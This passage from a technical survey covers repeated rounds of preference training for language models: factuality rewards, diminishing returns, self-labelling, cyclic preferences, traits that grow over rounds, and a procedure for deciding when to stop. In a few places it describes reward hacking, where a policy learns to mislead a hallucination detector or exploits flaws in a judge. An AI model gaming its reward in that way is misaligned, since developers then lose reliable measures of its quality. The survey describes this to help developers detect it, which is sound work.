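Other methods make the training signal more precise. Ordinary DPO favours everything in a chosen response, including its false sentences. *Mask-DPO* (2025) labels each sentence as correct or incorrect, and trains only on the correct sentences in chosen responses and the incorrect ones in rejected responses. *Features as Rewards* (2026) detects likely hallucinations from a model's internal activations. The detector reads activations from a frozen copy of the original model, so training can't change the activations it was built for. The policy might still learn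 to produce text that misleads the detector.

*Only Say What You Know* (2026) targets calibration in long answers and uses both the binary reward and a VeriScore reward as baselines. The earlier methods transferred poorly to a common benchmark, so tests that compare such rewards on the same model will be more useful than each method's own results.

### Factuality from round to round

Almost all of these results come from a single factuality stage. Scores after each round of a repeated schedule are hard to find, and there seem to be none for an alternating schedule such as D-R-D-R.

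The closest case is *FactAlign* (2024), which describes three rounds of training on Gemma-2B. The method, a variant of KTO, labels individual responses and sentences as desirable or undesirable instead of comparing pairs. A response counts as desirable if its F1@100 is above the model's own average. The finished model's F1@100 was 40% higher than the original's in relative terms, and its MT-Bench score was 29% higher, but these figures don't show what each round added.

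Amatya and colleagues retrained FactAlign for three rounds without the general-purpose data in the original mixture. After the third round, F1@100 was 2.6 points lower than before training. In their tests, the published FactAlign model improved on its starting point by 2.7 points. The original experiments also showed no gain without the general-purpose data. The single retraining run, with its incomplete mixture, shows that three rounds of factuality training don't guarantee a gain, but it can't establish how factuality usually changes over rounds.

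*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports up to six rounds of DPO on a model that reconstructs text from another model's internal activations. The reconstructions became more accurate, mostly in the first few rounds, but also more repetitive. The model had a specific input to describe, so the result provides little evidence about how repeated DPO affects recall of facts from memory.

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) uses TruthfulQA's questions to compare two new methods with standard repeated RLHF. The new methods won 63% and 55% of the comparisons that weren't ties. A language model chose the better answer in each pair, so these percentages measure its preferences rather than the answers' accuracy. They also compare only finished models, so they don't show how the models changed from round to round.

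A developer can produce the missing series by running the same factuality tests after every round, with the evidence source and judge held fixed. The checker used for evaluation should differ from the one that supplies the reward. Several patterns would point to a particular fault:

| Change after a round | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Precision rises, supported claims fall | Shorter or vaguer answers |
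| Supported and false claims both rise | More detail, some of it guessed |
| Precision and supported claims rise, win rate falls | True but irrelevant claims |
| Accuracy on attempted questions rises, attempts fall | More abstention, not necessarily more knowledge |
| TruthfulQA falls, precision in long answers holds | Weaker resistance to misconceptions, or trouble with the test's format |

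## Diminishing returns and when to stop

Each round usually improves the model less than the one before. Gains shrink even when the judge makes no mistakes, so a smaller gain alone doesn't mean something has gone wrong.

### Shrinking gains with a perfect judge

If the reward never changes, every round reaches its exact optimum and the reference policy resets each time, $T$ rounds produce the same policy as a single round with a penalty of $\beta/T$:

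$$\pi_T(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z_T(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{T\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $Z_T(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one.

In this example, a prompt has only two possible responses, and their rewards differ by $\beta$. The table gives the probability of the better response, in per cent, for two starting points.

| Rounds completed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
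|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both responses equally likely at the start | 50 | 73 | 88 | 95 | 98 | 99 | 99.8 |
| Better response rare at the start | 1 | 3 | 7 | 17 | 36 | 60 | 80 |

When the better and worse responses start out equally likely, the first four rounds add 23, 15, 7 and 3 points. When the better response starts out rare, the gains grow until the fifth round and then shrink. A small gain in the first round is therefore weak evidence that further rounds won't help.

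The formula also gives the speed of improvement for any number of responses. Treating $T$ as a continuous quantity,

$$\frac{d}{dT}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_T}[r]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_T}(r)}{\beta}$$

The average reward rises fastest when the model's responses to a prompt differ a lot in quality. As the model settles on its best responses, this variation shrinks, and so does the gain from another round. A developer can roughly forecast that gain before running the round by sampling several responses to each prompt and measuring how widely their scores vary.

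Repeated rounds are useful mainly because they can bring in new prompts, new labels and responses from the current model. Most published plateaus occurred when one of these ran short. Rounds that only apply the same reward again use more compute than lowering $\beta$ would.

### A model that labels its own responses

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, repeated DPO without an outside judge. They started from Zephyr 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B, both already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. In each round, the latest model $\pi_t$ generated 16 responses to every prompt. The researchers scored these with DPO's implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi_t/\pi_{t-1})$, which compares the latest model with the one before it. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt formed a pair for the next round of DPO, and $\pi_t$ became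 the new reference.

In the ideal case, this reward contains no new information. A DPO stage that fitted it exactly would produce

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_t(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)}{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)}$$

so each round would repeat the change made by the original DPO stage, mistakes included.

The researchers added two safeguards. They subtracted a length penalty from the score and set its size so that the chosen and rejected responses had about the same average length. In a one-round test on Zephyr, this raised the length-controlled win rate from 13.3% to 18.9% and shortened the average answer from 2,570 characters to 2,109. Doubling the penalty cut answers to 876 characters and the win rate to 14.4%. They also mixed in some of the original preference pairs, which made up half of the training data for Zephyr and a tenth for Llama 3.

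These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. The last two rows come from a comparison in which the model graded its own responses out of five, much as in Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding method.

| Model and labels | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, implicit reward | 12.7 | 19.0 | 20.7 | 14.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, implicit reward | 18.2 | 25.1 | 27.6 | 20.6 |
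| Zephyr 7B, own grades | 12.7 | 15.4 | 14.1 | 14.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, own grades | 18.2 | 20.3 | 21.8 | 16.9 |

With the implicit reward, the first round added more than 6 points, the second added about 2, and the third lost nearly 7. A loss that large is unlikely to be sampling noise on 805 prompts. The adjustment for length can't explain it either, because the raw win rates also fell by about 5 points. The loss occurred even though both safeguards were in place.

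Every round used the same prompts, and Chen and colleagues suggest that new ones might have reduced the drop, but they didn't test this. Worsening labels could also explain the drop. On 500 pairs of Zephyr's responses, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same data. This is a better result for implicit rewards than Lin and colleagues found. But the pairs came from the first round, soon after the DPO stage that had trained the model on preference data, and agreement may have been much lower by the third round.

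Continuing to train on the original pairs was even riskier for Zephyr, which fell from 13.4% to 5.0% after a second run on them. Llama 3 rose slightly, from 20.2% to 21.0%. Models trained with the same recipe can evidently tolerate very different amounts of repetition, so the number of rounds used in another team's paper isn't much of a guide.

### New prompts and a schedule that fell anyway

Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, used new prompts in every round and scored responses with a separate, fixed reward model. They ran DPO on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B, sampling six responses per prompt and pairing the best with the worst. They also tested a method called eva, which picks old prompts whose best and worst responses have very different scores and has a language model rewrite them into new, usually harder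 ones.

The table gives win rates on Arena-Hard. People wrote most of the new prompts, but in the rows marked "rewritten", eva supplied them from the second round onward.

| Prompts per round | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000, new | 41.3 | 51.6 | 59.8 | 61.2 | – |
| 20,000, new | 41.3 | 53.2 | 47.0 | 46.8 | – |
| 60,000, one round | 41.3 | 58.9 | – | – | – |
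| 10,000, rewritten | 41.3 | 51.6 | 60.1 | 62.0 | 62.2 |
| 20,000, rewritten | 41.3 | 53.2 | 59.5 | 60.0 | 61.4 |

The first row shows typical diminishing returns, with gains of 10.3, 8.2 and 1.4 points. It also supports smaller, more frequent rounds. Two rounds of 10,000 prompts beat one round of 20,000 by 6.6 points and were about level with one round of 60,000.

The second row is harder to explain. The schedule didn't run out of prompts, since each round had new ones. Too much training within a single round is an unlikely cause, because the round with 60,000 prompts did well. Length may account for some of the difference, because these Arena-Hard scores aren't adjusted for it, and answers became 10% shorter between the first and third rounds of this schedule but 23% longer in the schedule with 10,000 prompts. Chance may account for more, since Ye and colleagues report one run per schedule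 with little tuning, and a drop of 6.2 points is about the smallest that 500 prompts can reliably detect. A developer who saw this pattern should repeat the second round with another seed before drawing any conclusion.

Another of their experiments gives firmer guidance on choosing prompts. Starting from the model that scored 51.6, they ran one more round on prompts rewritten from each of three selections. As the variance formula predicts, the score was highest (60.1) when the selected prompts had the widest gaps between best and worst response, lower (57.5) with a uniform selection, and lowest (52.3) when the gaps were narrowest.

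### New problems for a mathematics model

In *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (Jiao, Guo and colleagues, 2024), models kept improving for longer. The models solved each mathematics problem many times, and the researchers treated the most common answer as correct. They then used DPO to train the models to prefer solutions that reached this answer over those that didn't. Before these self-labelled rounds, each model had one round with answers from GPT-4o. The table shows accuracy on the MATH test.

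| Model and problems | SFT | GPT-4o's answers | Self 1 | Self 2 | Self 3 | Self 4 | Self 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, new problems each round | 53.8 | 55.0 | 55.9 | 56.6 | 57.0 | 57.4 | 57.8 |
| Mathstral 7B, same problems each round | 61.4 | 66.7 | 67.8 | 68.6 | 68.2 | – | – |

Llama's gains shrank from 0.9 to 0.4 points and then held steady, while Mathstral plateaued in its third self-labelled round (its 0.4-point drop is well within sampling error on 5,000 problems). The contrast fits the idea that new problems prolong the gains, but it doesn't prove it, because the model and the problem set both differ. Mathstral had also failed to improve on the problems used for Llama, so new problems evidently have to suit the model as well.

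With majority voting, a fixed problem set yields fewer preference pairs as training continues. A problem yields a pair only if the model's solutions disagree, and training makes the model more consistent. The problems that drop out include those on which it has become consistently wrong.

For coding, Jiao and colleagues ran many of the model's programs on the same test inputs and used the most common output for each input as the expected one. They checked these labels against known solutions and found that 62.7% were right in the first round and 66.8% in both the second and third. The score on the APPS coding test still rose from 18.0 to 19.1 in the third round, which added problems from another source. A model can therefore keep improving for a while when it trains on new problems, even if the labels get no more accurate.

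### Four causes and how to tell them apart

The plateau that Wolf and colleagues reported after about three rounds of reinforcement learning looks much like these results when plotted, but it may have a different cause and so could need a different remedy.

| Cause | Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Exhausted prompts | Responses to the training prompts are almost equally good, while responses to new prompts still vary in quality | New or harder prompts, chosen for a wide gap between the best and worst response |
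| A judge that no longer distinguishes responses | People see clear differences, but the judge agrees with them little more often than chance | Comparisons between recent responses and a retrained reward model, or a direct check |
| Lost diversity | Repeated samples are near copies of one another, on new prompts too | More varied sampling, some older data in the mixture, or a restart from an earlier checkpoint |
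| Overoptimisation | The training score rises while an independent judge's score stalls or falls | A return to the best earlier checkpoint, then a better reward model or a shorter round |

The first three can all produce a narrow spread of scores, but a small experiment can tell them apart. The developer samples eight responses to each of 200 training prompts and 200 new ones, scores them with the judge used in training, and asks people to compare some pairs of responses. If the judge gives similar scores to responses that people find clearly different, the judge is the likely cause. If the responses are alike, the developer can check whether this happens only on the training prompts or on the new ones too.

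When gains stall, developers can easily mistake a weak judge for exhausted prompts, and switching to new prompts then makes the problem worse. Ye and colleagues warn that rewritten prompts can fall outside what the reward model learned to score, so a developer who replaces the prompts should check the judge's accuracy on the new ones. Some loss of accuracy is normal. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model was less accurate when they tested it on better responses.

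Lost diversity and overoptimisation often occur together, but either can occur alone. A model can repeat one excellent answer, or it can produce many different answers that all exploit the same flaw in the judge. More varied sampling would help with the repetition but not with the exploited flaw.

Ye and colleagues suggest two further reasons for shrinking gains. The preference pairs become stale as the model moves away from the one that wrote them, and a network may lose some of its ability to learn after prolonged training. They didn't test either reason separately. A developer could test for the second by training both the latest checkpoint and the original SFT model on the same new data. If the SFT model gains much more on prompts where both started with similar scores, continued training has probably made the latest checkpoint harder to improve.

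### Preferences that go round in circles

All of this assumes that responses can be ranked from best to worst. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, studied what happens when they can't. Suppose response A is more accurate than B, B is friendlier than C, and C is shorter than A. If judges attend to a different quality in each comparison, they may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

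Their model of repeated training uses IPO, whose exact solution is easier to analyse than DPO's. Let $P(y\succ y')$ be the probability that judges prefer $y$ to $y'$, and let $\mu_t$ be the distribution that supplies the responses for comparison in round $t$. The next policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{(t)}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{y'}P(y\succ y')\,\mu_t(y')\Big)$$

Two settings control how much each round depends on the last. A share $\lambda$ of the responses comes from the current policy, and the rest come from a fixed source. The reference is a mixture in which $\alpha$ is the weight on the current policy, so $\alpha=0$ keeps the original reference and $\alpha=1$ resets it every round. (The paper defines $\beta$ the other way up, so that a larger value means a weaker penalty. The formulas here keep the usual meaning.)

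Suppose the policy mostly writes A. C wins most comparisons with A, so the next policies shift towards C. B then does well because it beats C, and once B is common, A starts winning again. If each of the three preferences holds with probability $\tfrac12+a$, and the fixed source and original reference treat all three responses equally, the policy fails to settle whenever

$$\alpha^2+\frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2}>1$$

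(The one exception is a policy that starts with all three responses exactly equal, because nothing then pushes it in any direction.)

Say judges prefer the winner 80% of the time, so $a=0.3$, and $\beta$ is 0.1. With the original reference and only on-policy responses, the left side is 3, and the policy cycles. If half of the responses come from the fixed source, the left side falls to 0.75, and a policy that starts near an even mixture of all three goes back to that mixture. With a reference that resets every round, $\alpha^2$ is already 1, so any on-policy data makes the policy cycle.

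Cycling is easy to miss because every round can look like progress. With a reset reference and on-policy data, each new policy maximises its win rate against the previous policy, minus a penalty for moving away from it. An unchanged policy would win exactly 50% of comparisons and incur no penalty, so any policy that changes must beat its predecessor more than half the time. After several such rounds, the policy can still return to where it started. Comparing each model with older checkpoints as well as its predecessor would reveal this.

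Resetting the reference has a different drawback when preferences are consistent. Chen and colleagues prove that if the responses have a clear enough order, the policy eventually puts all its probability on the best one, as the repeated-round formula implies. This collapse is fine for a sum with one right answer, but not for a request for a story. Keeping some weight on the original reference prevents complete collapse, though the policy can still come close if the penalty is weak. They find the same behaviour in DPO.

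They illustrated these results with ratings from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people scored responses on several qualities. For each prompt they took four responses, and for each pair of responses they picked one quality at random to decide the preference. After filtering, 118 prompts had cyclic preferences and 4,924 had a clear order. These numbers don't show how common cycles are in practice, because picking qualities at random helps create them. The researchers applied the update formula directly to the probabilities of the four responses rather than training a language model.

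The risk of cycling depends on the judge. A frozen reward model can't have cyclic preferences because it gives every response a score, but people and pairwise model judges can. A reward model that the developer retrains every round can too, because its ranking may change with the responses in the latest comparisons. A developer who finds a cycle can keep more weight on the original reference model, strengthen the KL penalty or add responses from a fixed source.

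### Traits that grow when weights carry over

Repeated training can also strengthen a habit that nobody chose to reward. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as superstitious optimism ("lucky") and a mystical, emotional tone ("bliss"), then measured whether each trait grew as the models trained on their own outputs. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further.)

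In the DPO experiments, the researchers first trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to prefer example responses that showed the trait over its own ordinary responses. In every later cycle, the chosen responses came from the previous cycle's model and the rejected ones from the original model, with no judge comparing them. This setup simulates users who always prefer the newest model, an extreme case because real users would probably object before a trait became absurd.

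The experiment had two versions. In the continued version, each cycle started from the previous cycle's weights and used that model as the reference. In the restart version, each cycle started from the original model, and only the data carried over. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100.

When training continued from the previous weights, the lucky and bliss traits grew over the cycles, in some runs to an extreme. With restarts, a trait grew only when a constant learning rate was combined with a large dataset in each cycle, and it stopped growing after the second cycle.

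The DPO loss alone doesn't explain why restarts helped. If training reached its exact optimum in the restart version, the result would be

$$\log\frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\text{constant}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model. With $\beta$ at 0.1, each cycle would multiply the model's departure from the original by ten. Real runs stop long before that. The likely explanation is that a limited number of updates can move the model only so far, and restarting keeps the total movement to what one run can achieve. This would also fit the exception, because a constant learning rate and more data let a single run go further. A developer who relies on restarts should therefore keep each run short too.

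Ordinary quality checks might not have caught the change early. In most of the lucky runs where the trait grew, GPT-4o-mini still rated the answers as coherent. In one example that Roe and colleagues examined closely, sentences were much shorter on average by the fourth cycle. The branching factor, their term for the number of plausible ways the model might continue its text, at first rose along with the trait and fell only in runs where coherence collapsed. A diversity score can therefore stay high while a model drifts, and sentence length may give an earlier warning.

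Supervised training on a model's own outputs was safer. The researchers restarted from the original model in most of these experiments, and traits usually faded or held steady. When they trained on free-form documents, a trait grew in only 12 of 270 trials. Some of these exceptions were very sensitive to small changes. In one case, adding two examples to the 24 that had introduced the trait made it fade instead of grow.

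Wolf and colleagues also found restarts more robust, though for a different reason and with a reward model as judge. Neither study tested a large model, but together they make a reasonable case for restarting whenever a schedule runs for more than a few rounds.

### A stopping procedure

Before the first round, the developer sets aside two groups of prompts, one for choosing between checkpoints and one for a final test, and picks at least two judges that play no part in labelling. They save the starting model's answers and record its average length, diversity and factual scores. They also decide on the smallest gain that would justify another round and how much the other measurements may worsen. Setting these limits later makes it too easy to excuse a disappointing result.

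After each round, the developer runs the same five checks:

1. **Held-out judges.** Compare the new model with a fixed baseline, with the best checkpoint so far, and with a checkpoint from two or three rounds earlier. People should judge a small sample too, at least when the two model judges disagree.
2. **Length.** Record the average length of answers and sentences. A rise in the raw win rate that disappears after adjustment for length doesn't count as a gain.
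3. **Diversity.** Sample several responses to each of a few hundred prompts and measure how similar they are. Some loss is normal, and matters more for open-ended requests than for mathematics.
4. **Factual checks.** Count true and false claims in long answers, and measure accuracy and abstention on short questions. A factual score can hold steady through several stages. In Ye and colleagues' runs, TruthfulQA stayed between 34.2% and 34.8% through a DPO round and a further round with eva.
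5. **Cost per point gained.** Divide the full cost of the round, including sampling, labels, training and evaluation, by the gain on the held-out judges' scores.

Ye and colleagues' schedule with 10,000 new prompts a round shows how quickly the cost per point can change. Each round needed 60,000 responses.

| Round | Gain on Arena-Hard, in points | Responses generated per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 5,800 |
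| 2 | 8.2 | 7,300 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 43,000 |

The last figure is very uncertain, because with 500 prompts the true change could be anywhere from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 8. A developer should consider that whole range before acting on a small gain or loss. Adding up the changes over several rounds also helps. In Jiao and colleagues' experiment, none of Llama's self-labelled rounds produced a gain that could be distinguished from noise, but the total gain of 2.8 points over five rounds could be, so a developer who judged only the latest round would have stopped too early.

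A large fall, such as the loss of nearly 7 points in the third rounds of Chen, Liu and colleagues' experiment, should stop the schedule at once. For smaller changes, a sensible rule is to stop after two consecutive rounds fail to beat the best checkpoint by the minimum gain. A clear breach of the limits on length, diversity or factuality should also stop the schedule, even if the judges prefer the new model.

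Before giving up on the schedule, the developer can run the small experiment that shows whether exhausted prompts, a weak judge or lost diversity is causing the stall, which takes far less work than another round. If the cause has a practical remedy, one more round with only that change is worth trying. If that round doesn't restore the gain, the developer should stop and release the best checkpoint.

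Choosing the highest-scoring of several checkpoints makes it look better than it is. If four models are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 1.8 points, the highest score will be about 1.8 points too high on average. The developer corrects for this by using the second group of prompts only once, to compare the chosen checkpoint with the starting model, and reporting that result.
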